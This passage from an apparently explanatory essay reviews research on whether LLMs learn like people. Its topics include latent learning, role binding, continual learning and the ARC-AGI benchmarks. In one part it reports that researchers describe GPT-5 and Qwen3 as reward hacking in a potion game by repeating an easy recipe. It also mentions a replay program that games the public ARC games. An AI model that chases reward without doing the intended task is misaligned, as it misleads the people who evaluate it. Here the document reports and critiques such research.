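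A second study, *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025), suggests that the problem goes well beyond reversals. Its title comes from experiments, begun in the 1920s, in which rats explored a maze when they were neither hungry nor thirsty. The rats ignored the food they passed but ran straight to it later when they were hungry, which showed that they had learned where it was before they needed it.

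In one test in *Latent learning*, a small transformer learned thousands of codes, each of which replaced 40 symbols with others. It saw the full table for every code and practised encoding messages, but for some codes the practice messages left out certain symbols. Afterwards it could recite the table, including those symbols, and could encode them if the table was in its prompt. Without the table, it got almost none of them right. A person who had memorised Morse code but had never sent a Q could recall the table and find Q in it.

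### Choosing what to practise

In all of these experiments, the researchers decided what the learner would study, but people outside a laboratory often have to decide for themselves. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 175 people in a game about brewing potions. Each of six potions had a secret recipe of two or four ingredients in a fixed order. On each turn, the player picked a potion, tried a recipe and found out whether it worked.

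After 144 turns, the players took a surprise test on all six potions and on two new ones they could work out from recipes they had already seen. People got 64% right on the six and 15% on the two new ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost perfect on the six and close to people on the new ones, but most other models scored below people on both.

GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B had succeeded more often than people during the game. They tended to find an easy recipe and repeat it, so they had learned fewer of the others by the time of the test. Molinaro and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means collecting rewards without doing what the designers intended. But the players weren't told about the test or rewarded for learning every recipe, so a low score partly reflects what a model practised rather than what it could have learned. The models still differed meaningfully from people, many of whom went through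 the potions in turn after solving them, apparently just because they wanted to learn.

The results depended a good deal on how the test was set up. GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning effort, did about as well as people on the new potions when the prompt asked it to think step by step. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did badly in the original game but much better when the same puzzle involved acrobatic moves instead of potions. The models' prompts also included a record of every turn, while people had to rely on memory, so the test did not show whether the models could retain what they had learned.

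### Reorganising a lesson and keeping it

These studies suggest a possible difference in kind that is more specific than a general weakness at generalising. People can reorganise what they learn and retain the result, whereas an LLM reorganises information mainly in its prompt and retains it mainly in its weights.

| Learner | Can it use the lesson in a new way? | Does it still have the lesson in a new session? |
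|---|---|---|
| Person | Often | Often, with some forgetting |
| LLM with the lesson in its prompt | Often | No |
| LLM fine-tuned on the lesson | Much less often, unless related facts help | Yes |

The division is not complete. Fine-tuning did produce some new inferences in the chess experiment and with the invented animals, and an LLM's ability to reason within a prompt comes from weights that changed during training. Not everyone reorganises a lesson, either, since 25 of Han and McClelland's 54 participants did not rely much on a ranking while learning.

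Whether this is a difference in kind depends on what would remove it. Larger versions of GPT-3 did no better at reversals, which supports a difference in kind, at least for models of that age. Training a model on its own conclusions worked much better, but somebody had to decide what kind of conclusions to ask for, and Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that this requires guessing which questions will matter later. People cannot foresee every question either, but more of the chess participants said they had a ranking in mind during the test than during the lessons, so some of them probably worked it out only when they needed it.

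In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) think that separating learning from use is a basic flaw in current AI. They write that models learn "essentially nothing" once people start using them. Engineers do much of the work that a child does for herself, such as choosing what to learn from and noticing when a method isn't working. They think a larger training set would not be enough, because the world keeps changing and unusual cases never run out.

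The proposed alternative has three parts. System A learns by observing, as in pretraining, and System B learns by acting, as in RL. System M monitors signs such as surprise and uncertainty, and selects which of the other two should learn and from what. It can also store experiences and replay them later, much as animals' brains seem to do during sleep. A toddler with a new toy might watch another child use it, try it herself, and go back to watching when she gets stuck. System M would switch between observing and acting in a similar way, without an engineer directing it.

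The rules of System M would stay fixed during an agent's lifetime, so a process like evolution would have to find good ones, perhaps over millions of simulated lifetimes. Dupoux and colleagues call their design a blueprint and say fully autonomous learners are probably decades away. They regard current methods for adapting a model during use as "minor variations" on a rigid system, and contrast them with children, who learn a whole language as they go.

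The paper is right that ordinary use leaves a model's weights unchanged, but saying that the model learns "essentially nothing" from it is too strong if learning within a prompt counts as learning. The comparison with children is also somewhat unfair, since a child takes years to learn a language. The paper explains well how the mechanisms differ, but it reports no experiment on whether larger models would still fall short.

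### Can memory join the two?

An LLM might not need to do both jobs in the same place. With retrieval, software stores documents outside the model and puts the relevant ones in the prompt. Chatbots already use retrieval to search the web and recall earlier conversations.

To test an ideal form of retrieval, Lampinen and colleagues trained and tested another version of the transformer that had learned the codes, this time with relevant documents and some irrelevant ones in its prompt. This version could encode symbols it had never practised with a given code, and did very well on reversed facts. In a maze task modelled on the rat experiments, retrieval helped the model find objects that had never been its goal, but the model still failed often.

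Retrieval worked well only if the model had also learned to reason about the retrieved material in its prompt. When the researchers removed training documents in which one part helped with another, accuracy fell to about 12% on reversed facts and 6% on the unpractised code symbols.

The larger problem is that the researchers always included a relevant document. Han and McClelland similarly gave Llama only the lessons that mattered for each question. People also do much better with that kind of help, as the hint in the radiation problem showed. Both studies show that a model can use the right memory well, but finding it among millions of others may be much harder.

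The other approach is continual learning, in which a model keeps updating its weights as it gains experience. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills when new training changes the weights that supported them. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes this loss as sudden and complete, and says it is as inevitable in modern LLMs as in the small networks of 35 years ago. The experiments on text-based environments support only a weaker claim, that forgetting is a serious risk and its severity depends on the training. Xi's model kept almost all of its shopping skill after training in a second environment, whereas Liu's lost more than half of a skill it had recently learned.

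Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old material into the new training or by using LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged. According to Transformer, LoRA works for small updates but not for large changes in what a model can do. Google's Titans design also keeps the main model fixed, but adds a small memory module that changes its own weights when the input is surprising. This is closer to learning on the job than storing information in a database is, because the memory is stored in weights.

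Synapse, a Georgia Tech method in which one model writes practice material for another, comes closer to combining the two abilities because it resembles Lampinen and colleagues' training on written conclusions. But Synapse follows a procedure fixed in advance, whereas the people in the chess experiment came up with a ranking without anyone suggesting it.

Predictions about continual learning differ widely. Patel called the lack of it a "huge huge problem" and did not expect a solution within a few years. Amodei has said it may be easier than it seems, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Amodei's company, Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects that scaling up existing systems will be enough to produce something indistinguishable from the human ability. Lambert's prediction is the most relevant to the resource criterion, because Amodei and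 Douglas could both be right even if the solution required a new learning method.

None of these methods guarantees that a model will reorganise what it stores. An agent that can write files could finish the chess lessons, save the five names in order and read them again a week later. Han and McClelland did not give their models a file to write in, but the models that reasoned in writing had the chance to work out the ranking and did not do so reliably.

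## Whether LLMs acquire abstract concepts

Premise 5 is that people form abstract concepts, which they can apply to new items whatever those items look like, and that LLMs do not, or do so much less reliably. The people who put five chess players in order, for example, had learned something they could use on new questions. Nobody can observe a concept directly, so most tests check what a person or model that has the concept can do.

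### What a concept allows

Someone who has the concept of lending can apply it to things she has never known anyone to lend, such as a telescope. She knows that whoever borrows something has to give it back. She can also keep track of who owes what when Ana lends Ben a drill and Ben lends Ana a ladder. Psychologists describe this as binding a role, such as borrower, to whoever or whatever fills it.

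She can also combine lending with other concepts, as in "he refused to lend her the car he had borrowed". She can recognise a loan when the word isn't used, as in "Ana gave Ben her drill for the weekend", and she knows that a man who asks to "borrow" a tissue isn't asking for a loan, because he won't return it.

A learner without the concept could still answer many cases correctly by using a large set of local rules. One rule might be that in sentences about libraries, the reader has to return the book. This rule is almost always right, but it fails when a reader lends the library a book for an exhibition. Learners with and without the concept would give the same answers on familiar cases, so telling them apart requires either testing unusual cases or examining their internal processing. Having one ability also doesn't guarantee having another, since a learner might handle new items well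 and still be misled by wording.

### The argument from systematicity

Anyone who can understand "Ana loves Ben" can also understand "Ben loves Ana". In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called this property of thought systematicity. They explained it by supposing that the mind has a symbol for each part of a thought and rules for combining the symbols, so anyone who can form one of these thoughts can also form the other.

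A neural network does not have to work like that, because someone could train one to respond correctly to "Ana loves Ben" but not to "Ben loves Ana". Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that a network that is not reliably systematic is a poor model of the mind. They also argued that if a network is systematic because it implements a system of symbols, then the symbols explain its thinking and the network is only the hardware.

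Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested 2018-era neural networks on SCAN, an artificial language of commands such as "walk twice", which the networks had to translate into actions such as WALK WALK. When the training commands were a random sample, the networks translated nearly all the others correctly. Lake and Baroni then removed from the training data every command that combined "jump" with other words. The training data still included "jump" by itself, along with "walk twice" and "look twice", but even the best network translated only about 1% of the new "jump" commands correctly. Because "jump" had always meant a single jump in training, a rule that covered just that case fitted the data as well as a general rule did.

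In 2023 Lake and Baroni used meta-learning to train a small standard transformer. They trained it on many tiny languages, each of which gave different meanings to the same made-up words. In one language, for example, "dax" might mean a red circle and "dax fep" three red circles. If "lug" meant a blue circle, "lug fep" had to mean three blue circles. Because the meanings changed from one language to the next, memorising them didn't help, and the network had to infer each language from the examples it was given.

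People and the network each followed about 80% of the instructions in a new language correctly. The network also made some of the same mistakes as people, partly because Lake and Baroni had included such mistakes in its training. With similar practice, a network also handled SCAN's jump commands almost perfectly, but it still failed at commands that needed longer sequences of actions than it had practised.

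The second result shows that an ordinary neural network can be systematic, so the SCAN failures of 2018 are no longer good evidence of a permanent limit. It weakens Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument less, because that argument was about why people are systematic. They could reply that the network became systematic only because its training required it, or that it had learned to implement a symbol system. Neither reply supports premise 5, because an LLM that acquired symbols through training would have what, according to premise 5, it lacks.

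It is unclear how much of this practice an LLM gets from ordinary text. A novel introduces characters whose names mean nothing outside the book, and a computer program defines variables that exist only in that program. But most words keep their meanings from one page to the next, and GPT-4 did worse on the made-up languages than the small network did.

### Letter puzzles in strange alphabets

One way to test whether a learner can apply a relation to new items is to keep the relation and replace everything else. Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, including Mitchell, did this in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024), using simpler letter puzzles than Mitchell and Lewis had used. They tested 62 adults, 42 children aged seven to nine, and four LLMs.

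Everyone solved five puzzles in the Latin alphabet, five in the Greek alphabet and five in an invented alphabet that began `* @ % ! ^ # ~ $ {`. The rules were nearly the same each time. For example, in the Latin alphabet, if `a b` changes to `a c`, then `g h` changes to `g i`, and in the invented alphabet, if `* @` changes to `* %`, then `~ $` changes to `~ {`. People and models received each alphabet as an ordered list.

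| | Latin | Greek | Invented symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 (405 billion weights) | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 (27 billion weights) | 60% | 39% | 14% |

GPT-4o scored 23 percentage points higher than the children with the Latin alphabet and 19 points lower with the symbols. The people did equally well with all three alphabets.

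A model could fail such a puzzle because it can't find the next symbol in the list. Lewis and Mitchell included a check for this in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), and Stevenson and colleagues ran one too. They asked the models directly which symbol came one or two places before or after another. Claude 3.5 did about equally well on these questions in every alphabet, yet its score on the analogies fell from 68% to 46%. It could find a neighbouring symbol when asked, but was less good at inferring from an example that it needed one. Most people given the radiation problem were in a similar position before they got the hint.

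Some of the gap comes from how answers were marked. If `d e` changes to `d f f`, the expected answer for `g h` is `g i i`, but someone could also copy the ending literally and answer `g f f`. Stevenson and colleagues accept that such literal answers are defensible but counted them as wrong. People never gave literal answers, but 5% to 21% of the models' answers were literal. Counting these as right would raise GPT-4o's average across the three alphabets from 65% to 78%, above the children's 66%.

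The models also had to answer within ten tokens, too few to reason in writing. Stevenson and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 solved puzzles in unfamiliar alphabets by writing and running code that gave each letter a number. They consider this very different from what children do, but a child who runs a finger along the list and counts is doing something somewhat similar.

The results are good evidence that these models' grasp of "next" and "previous" depended on the alphabet and that people's did not. They are weaker evidence of a difference in kind, because larger models in each family did markedly better with the symbols than smaller ones, and all the models date from 2024 or earlier.

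### The same problem as a recipe and as a graph

Suppose that you are making an egg salad with friends. The eggs take 10 minutes to boil and 5 to cool. Chopping the vegetables takes 8 minutes, and mixing everything at the end takes 2. Someone can chop while the eggs boil, so the shortest possible time is the length of the longest chain of steps that have to wait for each other:

10 + 5 + 2 = 17 minutes

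Adding up all the steps would give 25 minutes. Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, wrote problems like this in three forms: as everyday tasks in English, as graphs that list which step comes before which, and as Python code. The same procedure solves all three. They trained models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights on one form and tested them on all three.

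Training usually helped a good deal with the form the model was trained on, but did not reliably help with the others. After training only on graphs, the smallest model added up all the times in the English problems, so it would have answered 25 minutes for the salad. Larger models showed the same pattern.

The graph practice was still useful, however. Lin and colleagues next trained the smallest model in two stages, and also tested it on the same problems in African American Vernacular English, a dialect not used in its practice problems.

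| Training | Standard English | African American Vernacular English |
|---|---|---|
| 40 steps of English | 53.8% | Not given |
| 80 steps of English | 69.8% | 50.7% |
| 40 steps of graphs, then 40 of English | 78.2% | 57.3% |
| 40 steps of English, then 40 of graphs | 43.1% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4o, without this training | 78.2% | 72.4% |

After forty steps of training in English, the model scored 78.2% if it had practised with graphs first and 53.8% if it had not. Bransford and Schwartz thought ordinary tests miss this kind of faster later learning. But practising with code first lowered the final score to 38.2%, probably because the model had learned little from the code.

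A single score can mislead because it doesn't show how much a model depends on the wording. The small model and GPT-4o tied in standard English, and both seemed to have the procedure, but when the wording changed to the dialect, the small model lost 21 points and GPT-4o lost only 6.

Lin and colleagues say that people, unlike their models, can transfer a procedure from one form to another after minimal exposure. They tested no people, and their comparison overstates how easily people do this. The physics pupils in Bassok and Holyoak's study rarely applied their formula to algebra.

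### Languages nobody speaks

*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) looked for tasks in which familiar text patterns would lead a model to the wrong answer. The title refers to the view that LLMs only recombine words according to how they usually occur together. The researchers described the rules of invented languages in plain English, gave no examples of the correct output, and ran each of five model settings 50 times per rule.

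One test measured how often GPT-4o's stories used letter pairs from a list of pairs that are rare in English. When the prompt asked for an ordinary English story without giving the list, the listed pairs made up a median of 0% of the letter pairs in the stories. When the prompt gave the list but made the same request, the median was 0.2%. When it asked for a story in a language built from the listed pairs, the median was 57%. The model was therefore responding to what the prompt told it to do with the pairs, and listing them had only a small effect by itself.

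The translation tasks test role binding more directly. In one invented system, the ending -qw marks the past, -jx the present and -kz the future. In the target system, -jx marks the past, -kz the present and -qw the future, so a model that copies the endings will get every tense wrong. The task combined about 15 such constraints, including word-order changes and a metaphor linking time with family relationships. All the models' answers were closer to the right answer than random strings were.

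A harder task had about 17 constraints and replaced letters with digits and punctuation, so the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. Zimmerman and colleagues scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how many short runs of characters it shared with the correct one. Qwen had a median of 0.65 when it reasoned in writing first, and occasionally produced the exact answer. GPT-4o had a median of 0.06, and two other models had medians of 0. Qwen did no better than GPT-4o without written reasoning.

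These results are hard to explain if models only repeat common combinations of words. But the prompt stated every rule, so the results show that some models can apply an abstract rule, not that they would have found it themselves. Zimmerman and colleagues claim only to have shown that such abstraction exists in LLMs, not that it matches human understanding. They had no human comparison group, and most people would need a pencil and paper to keep track of 17 constraints. Qwen may have used its written reasoning in the same way.

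### How a model keeps track of roles

Researchers can also look inside a model for signs of a general rule. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied how a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights completes patterns like this one:

moss tin moss, cup ray cup, fox pen …

Under the rule Yang and colleagues call ABA, the third word in each group repeats the first, so "fox, pen" should be followed by "fox". Under ABB, the third word repeats the second, so the answer would be "pen". They picked the words at random, so associations between particular words were useless. The model got 95% right.

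The researchers traced the answer to three groups of attention heads, which are components that carry information from one position in the text to another:

1. Heads in the early layers compare the words in each group and mark the role, A or B, that the third word plays.
2. Heads in the middle layers continue the pattern of roles and predict that an A comes next.
3. Heads in the later layers find the word that plays role A in the unfinished group, which is "fox".

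To check that the early heads record roles and not just words, they compared groups such as "cup ray cup" and "ray cup cup". Both end in "cup", but "cup" plays role A in one and role B in the other. The researchers copied the model's activations for the last word of the ABB groups into a run on the ABA prompt. If these activations held only the word, copying them should change nothing. If they held the role, the model should move from "fox" towards "pen". The size of the effect is

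score = (pen − fox after copying) − (pen − fox before copying)

where "pen" and "fox" stand for the scores the model gives those words before it turns them into probabilities. A fairly small set of heads produced the predicted change. Disabling the heads with the largest effects quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. When the researchers disabled low-scoring heads from the same layers instead, they had to remove almost all of the heads to do the same damage.

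This is stronger evidence of role binding than any test score, because the researchers changed the role inside the model and got the answer that the new role implied. However, it covers only one model and two very simple rules, and the roles were not perfectly abstract, since the activations also kept some trace of the particular word. Yang and colleagues think the result partly vindicates Fodor and Pylyshyn, because the network seems to reason using something like symbols, although nobody built them in.

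### When a model learns the rule

Li and Webb (2026) asked why such roles develop in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* They trained small networks from scratch on similar patterns and varied the training data. They then swapped the average activation for one role with the average for the other and measured the "flip rate", which is how often the model switched to the answer that the other rule would give.

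With a vocabulary of 500 or more words, the flip rate was close to 100% by the time the model was good at the task. With 100 words, the model also got about 95% of new patterns right, but its flip rate was only 5%. It had not simply memorised the answers. Each pattern used four different words and one of two rules, so the number of possible patterns was

2 × 100 × 99 × 98 × 97 ≈ 188 million

and the model trained on 2 million of them. Li and Webb think it relied on statistical regularities about individual words, which happened to be good enough for new cases too. A low flip rate does not prove this, because the model might have stored the roles in a form that the swap did not affect.

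In a second test, which did not depend on the swap, Li and Webb trained models on data in which half of the words always played role A and the other half always played role B. They then tested the models with these roles reversed, as when a reader lends a book to a library. Models with a vocabulary of 100 did very well on patterns that kept the usual roles but failed on the reversed ones. Models with a larger vocabulary still followed the rule.

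Models could also learn to use roles without a larger vocabulary. With the vocabulary held at 100 words, training on ten rules instead of two raised the flip rate from 5% to 95%. Models with small vocabularies eventually developed roles too if training continued long after they had become accurate. The design of the network mattered much less, and even one without attention heads reached a flip rate of 100%.

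Making the network bigger did not help. With a vocabulary of 50, a network with 86 million weights had a flip rate of 0% when it first became accurate, while one with about half a million had a rate of 96%. Li and Webb suggest that the small network lacked the capacity for the statistical shortcut, so it had to learn the rule.

Varied data and longer training closed the gap here, which suggests a difference of degree by the resource criterion. Enlarging the network alone did not close it. In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) argue that abstraction rarely emerges from scale alone and that developers should train models on explicit structures, such as networks of linked facts. Li and Webb's experiments support their view that variety is important, but also show that a network can develop roles without being given the structure.

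The implications for LLMs are less clear. Their vocabularies are far larger than any in these experiments, but ordinary text is also full of words that favour one role. In sentences about dogs and biting, for example, the dog usually does the biting. The small networks also reproduced only the first of the three groups of heads that Yang and colleagues found in Llama, and they applied the rule by a different method.

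### Orbits without gravity

Accurate predictions do not guarantee that a model has the concept a scientist would use. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the orbits of planets, and it learned to predict their paths very accurately. A physicist would explain those paths with Newton's law of gravitation:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. At twice the distance, the force is a quarter as strong.

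Vafa and colleagues tested whether the model had learned anything like this law by fine-tuning it to predict forces. They reasoned that how a model extrapolates from a little new information reveals what it has already learned. The fine-tuned model predicted forces poorly, and the formula they found to fit its predictions made no physical sense. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), which looks for the cause of this failure in the model's inductive biases, reports that Newton's forces did not appear in the model's internal representations even after training on up to 20 billion tokens.

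This is a reason not to infer a concept from a high score, but it is weak evidence on whether LLMs are worse than people. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses in 1609 without knowing the law of gravitation, which Newton did not publish until 1687. Newton could also draw on the motion of falling objects and the tides. A model that sees only orbits, and is trained only to predict them, is at best in Kepler's position.

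The difference between this model and Li and Webb's networks may also explain the failure. Reversing the roles of the words made the networks' shortcut fail, and varied data made it less useful to begin with. A good method for extending an ellipse works for almost any planet, so more orbits of the same kind would do little to make the model replace it. An LLM, however, has been trained on physics textbooks and can state Newton's law, so the test would be whether it uses the law when a problem doesn't mention gravity.

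### Whether people meet the same standard

People's own concepts depend partly on content. In a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s, four cards show A, D, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. To test this rule, you have to turn over the A and the 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break it. Usually about one adult in ten gets this right.

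In the Wason selection task, people choose which cards to turn over to test a conditional rule. Most fail when the cards show letters and numbers. But when the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18, and the cards show beer, cola, 25 and 16, most correctly choose beer and 16. Both versions have the same logic, so if an abstract concept has to work whatever the items look like, most adults do not have the concept of a conditional rule. Yang and colleagues point out that LLMs show similar effects of content, and suggest that the brain may also process symbols only approximately.

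Examples influence people even when they know the rule. In 1983 Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman found that people rated 3 as a better example of an odd number than 447, though the same people would say that a number is either odd or it isn't. So the trace of the particular item that Yang and colleagues found in Llama doesn't show that the model lacks the concept. Familiar cases influence experts too, which is why the chess masters recalled less of a mirror-image position.

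The children in Stevenson and colleagues' study are a useful comparison because their concepts were still developing. On the hardest puzzle, which combined stepping back a letter with doubling, the children averaged 38% across the three alphabets, about the same as GPT-4o's 39% and below Llama's 44%. Adults scored 81%. Like the models, the children found some rules difficult, but an unfamiliar alphabet did not make the puzzles harder for them.

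The claim in premise 5 that LLMs do not form abstract concepts is therefore too strong. Llama represents roles that it can apply to arbitrary words, and small networks can learn to do so from varied examples. The claim that LLMs do this less reliably than people has better support, at least for simple relations and for models up to 2024. It has less support for relations such as Wason's rule, on which people are also unreliable.

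## Learning an unfamiliar task on the spot

Premise 6 is that LLMs cannot make up for their weaknesses by learning an unfamiliar task on the spot from the prompt. Researchers mostly test this with puzzles and games that are new to the model. Scores on the best-known of these tests, ARC-AGI-3, rose steeply during 2026. Whether that refutes the premise depends on what caused the rise.

### Chollet's measure of learning

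A program that has played millions of games of chess against itself may beat every human player, but its strength does not tell us how good it is at learning. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a learner acquires new skills. In simplified form, each task contributes this much to his measure:

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

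Generalisation difficulty is how much of the solution the learner still has to work out after finding the simplest method that handles the practice cases. Priors are how much of the solution the learner had before practice. Experience is how much useful information the learner gained during practice, so seeing the same thing twice adds little.

The full formula averages this over the courses of practice a learner might get, counting only those that bring the learner to a chosen skill level and giving more weight to the likelier ones. It then averages over a stated range of tasks, giving more weight to the more important ones.

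Suppose two people reach the same level at a card game with a difficulty of 12, in invented units. Ana starts with 2 units of relevant knowledge and needs 4 of practice. Dividing the difficulty by the sum of the two gives her a score of 12/6 = 2. Ben has played a similar game for years, so he starts with 8 units of knowledge and needs only 1 of practice, which gives him 12/9, or about 1.3. Ben learned faster, but Chollet's measure ranks him lower because he had less left to learn.

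Chollet defined these quantities by the length of the shortest program that does a given job. No general procedure can compute that length, so a test can only approximate the measure. He designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) as such a test.

### Grid puzzles

An ARC puzzle usually shows two to four pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule might be that all the coloured shapes fall to the bottom. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the puzzles draw only on knowledge that people acquire very early, such as what an object is. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but combined more rules, and the time people took on a typical puzzle rose from 30 seconds to about 300.

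Scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed below 20% until 2024, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). Then models began to reason at length before answering, and researchers began to use test-time training, which briefly trains a model on the examples in each puzzle. Test-time training reached 53.5% on hidden puzzles in 2024. This shows that a program can learn from a few examples, but because the method changes the model's weights, it doesn't show that a program can do so from a prompt alone. On ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize reported 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, and 54% for a system that had Gemini 3 Pro refine its answers.

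The foundation suspects practice explains part of this progress. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the reasoning that worked. Millions of such puzzles could cover most of the rules a hidden puzzle might use. As evidence, the foundation cites a run in which Gemini 3 Deep Think received grids of numbers and wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. ARC uses those colours for those numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model had clearly seen ARC data in training, but the public puzzles are all over the web, so we can't tell from this how much of its score came from practising them.

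### Seeing the grid

People see an ARC puzzle as a picture, whereas an LLM usually gets it as a string of numbers. In a grid 30 cells wide, a cell and the one directly below it are 30 numbers apart in the string. If a puzzle doubles the size of every shape, a person still sees the same shapes, but the string is quite different.

Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, trained a vision network on ARC alone, without any text. The network had 18 million weights, a tiny fraction of the number in an LLM. Their first version had almost no built-in knowledge of space and scored about 27% on ARC-AGI-1. They then encoded positions in two dimensions, had the network process small patches of the picture, and trained it on moved or enlarged copies of each puzzle. These changes raised the score to 54.5%, compared with 44.0% for GPT-5. A group of such networks reached 60.4%, about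 the same as the 60.2% that an earlier study found for the average person.

This result is good evidence that a large part of the human advantage on ARC-AGI-1 came from knowing how pictures work. A text model's low score could therefore reflect poor visual understanding as much as poor reasoning. The result is weaker evidence that the network learns as people do, because it had trained on about 400,000 pairs of grids from 400 other puzzles, and that practice counts against it under Chollet's measure. The best version also scored only 11.1% on ARC-AGI-2.

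### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The first level is easy enough to serve as a lesson, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

The score depends on how many actions the player takes. For each completed level,

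level score = (human actions / player's actions)²

If people need 10 actions to complete a level, a model that needs 20 scores 25% and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Later levels carry more weight, so in a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. A model that completed every level of every game but took three times as many actions as people would score only 11%, so a low score does not always mean that the model failed to learn the rules.

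The number of actions a player takes measures experience in Chollet's formula, and using new games keeps the difficulty high. But the score doesn't account for priors, the knowledge a player starts with. The designers assume every player brings only the basic knowledge the games require, and a player who has practised on thousands of similar games loses no points for it.

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that only actions in the game count, however long the model reasons between them. A model can therefore try out many moves in its reasoning before making one. Byrnes would want to count that imagined practice too, as he counted it for programs that simulate Atari games.

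### Who the human baseline is

More than 400 untrained people tried the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles to establish that people could solve each one. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation invited 486 members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco. They received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. Ten people tried each candidate game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level on their first attempt. The baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among those who completed it.

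"Humans can solve 100%" therefore means that at least two people in ten solved each game, not that a typical person would score 100%. Someone who gets stuck on level 4 doesn't affect that level's baseline. OpenAI used the foundation's logs to estimate that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human score, but a score well below 100% is unsurprising given how the foundation chose the games and set the baseline.

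The choice of games also favours people. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the designers of every version have aimed for tasks that are "easy for humans, hard for AI". That is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but the resulting gap is weak evidence about unfamiliar tasks in general. The action counts also don't show how people work out the rules, so *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) recorded people thinking aloud as they played.

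### From 0.5% to 99.9%

| Date in 2026 | Model | Harness | Score on hidden games |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own context management | 99.9% |

Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% come from different harnesses, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Many people had compared the two scores, including The Next Web in its own coverage. On the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

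Memory handling accounts for a good deal of the difference between harnesses. OpenAI examined Sol's games in July and found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action. Sol therefore had to work the game out again every turn, which would make a person play badly too. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. That is room for at most 42 frames of 4,096 cells each, and some of these games take hundreds of actions. With both problems fixed, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

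Astra also seems to have benefited more from keeping a usable record of the game than from thinking longer about each move. It scored 96.7% with OpenAI's context management and its reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% with maximum effort on the standard harness.

But better memory handling cannot explain the whole rise. Sol had much the same memory features and scored only 38.3%, even though it played the public games, which are easier than the hidden ones on which Astra scored 99.9%. Astra also scored 62.7% on the standard harness, which did not give it those features. If the average person scores no higher on the hidden games than the 48% OpenAI estimated for the public ones, Astra beat the average person even on the standard harness.

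Astra also seems to learn the games rather than get through them by luck. ARC Prize reports that, with OpenAI's context management and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. On the standard harness, it kept notes in its own shorthand, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a plan to change the lengths of two coloured parts. The models that Han and McClelland tested did not put five chess players in order even when they could reason in writing, whereas Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games and wrote them down in a form it could use.

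ARC Prize found that a leading model usually either fails to understand a game or plays it in about as few actions as a person. It had expected models to need many more actions than people even on the games they solved. The result counts against the view that models learn as people do but more slowly, because a slower learner should need more actions on the games it solves.

However, Astra's 99.9% score on the 55 hidden games cost about $340 a game, compared with about $13 for a human tester before bonuses. Much of the $340 paid for computation that isn't counted in the score.

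### What hidden games rule out

Developers can't train a model on hidden games, which rules out the simplest kind of cheating. To show that this is a real concern with the public games, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on all of them by replaying human players' moves. Strands Agents, which makes software for connecting models to tasks, reported a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with its own harness, compared with the official 30.16%. The two figures are probably not comparable, because outsiders can normally run only the public games.

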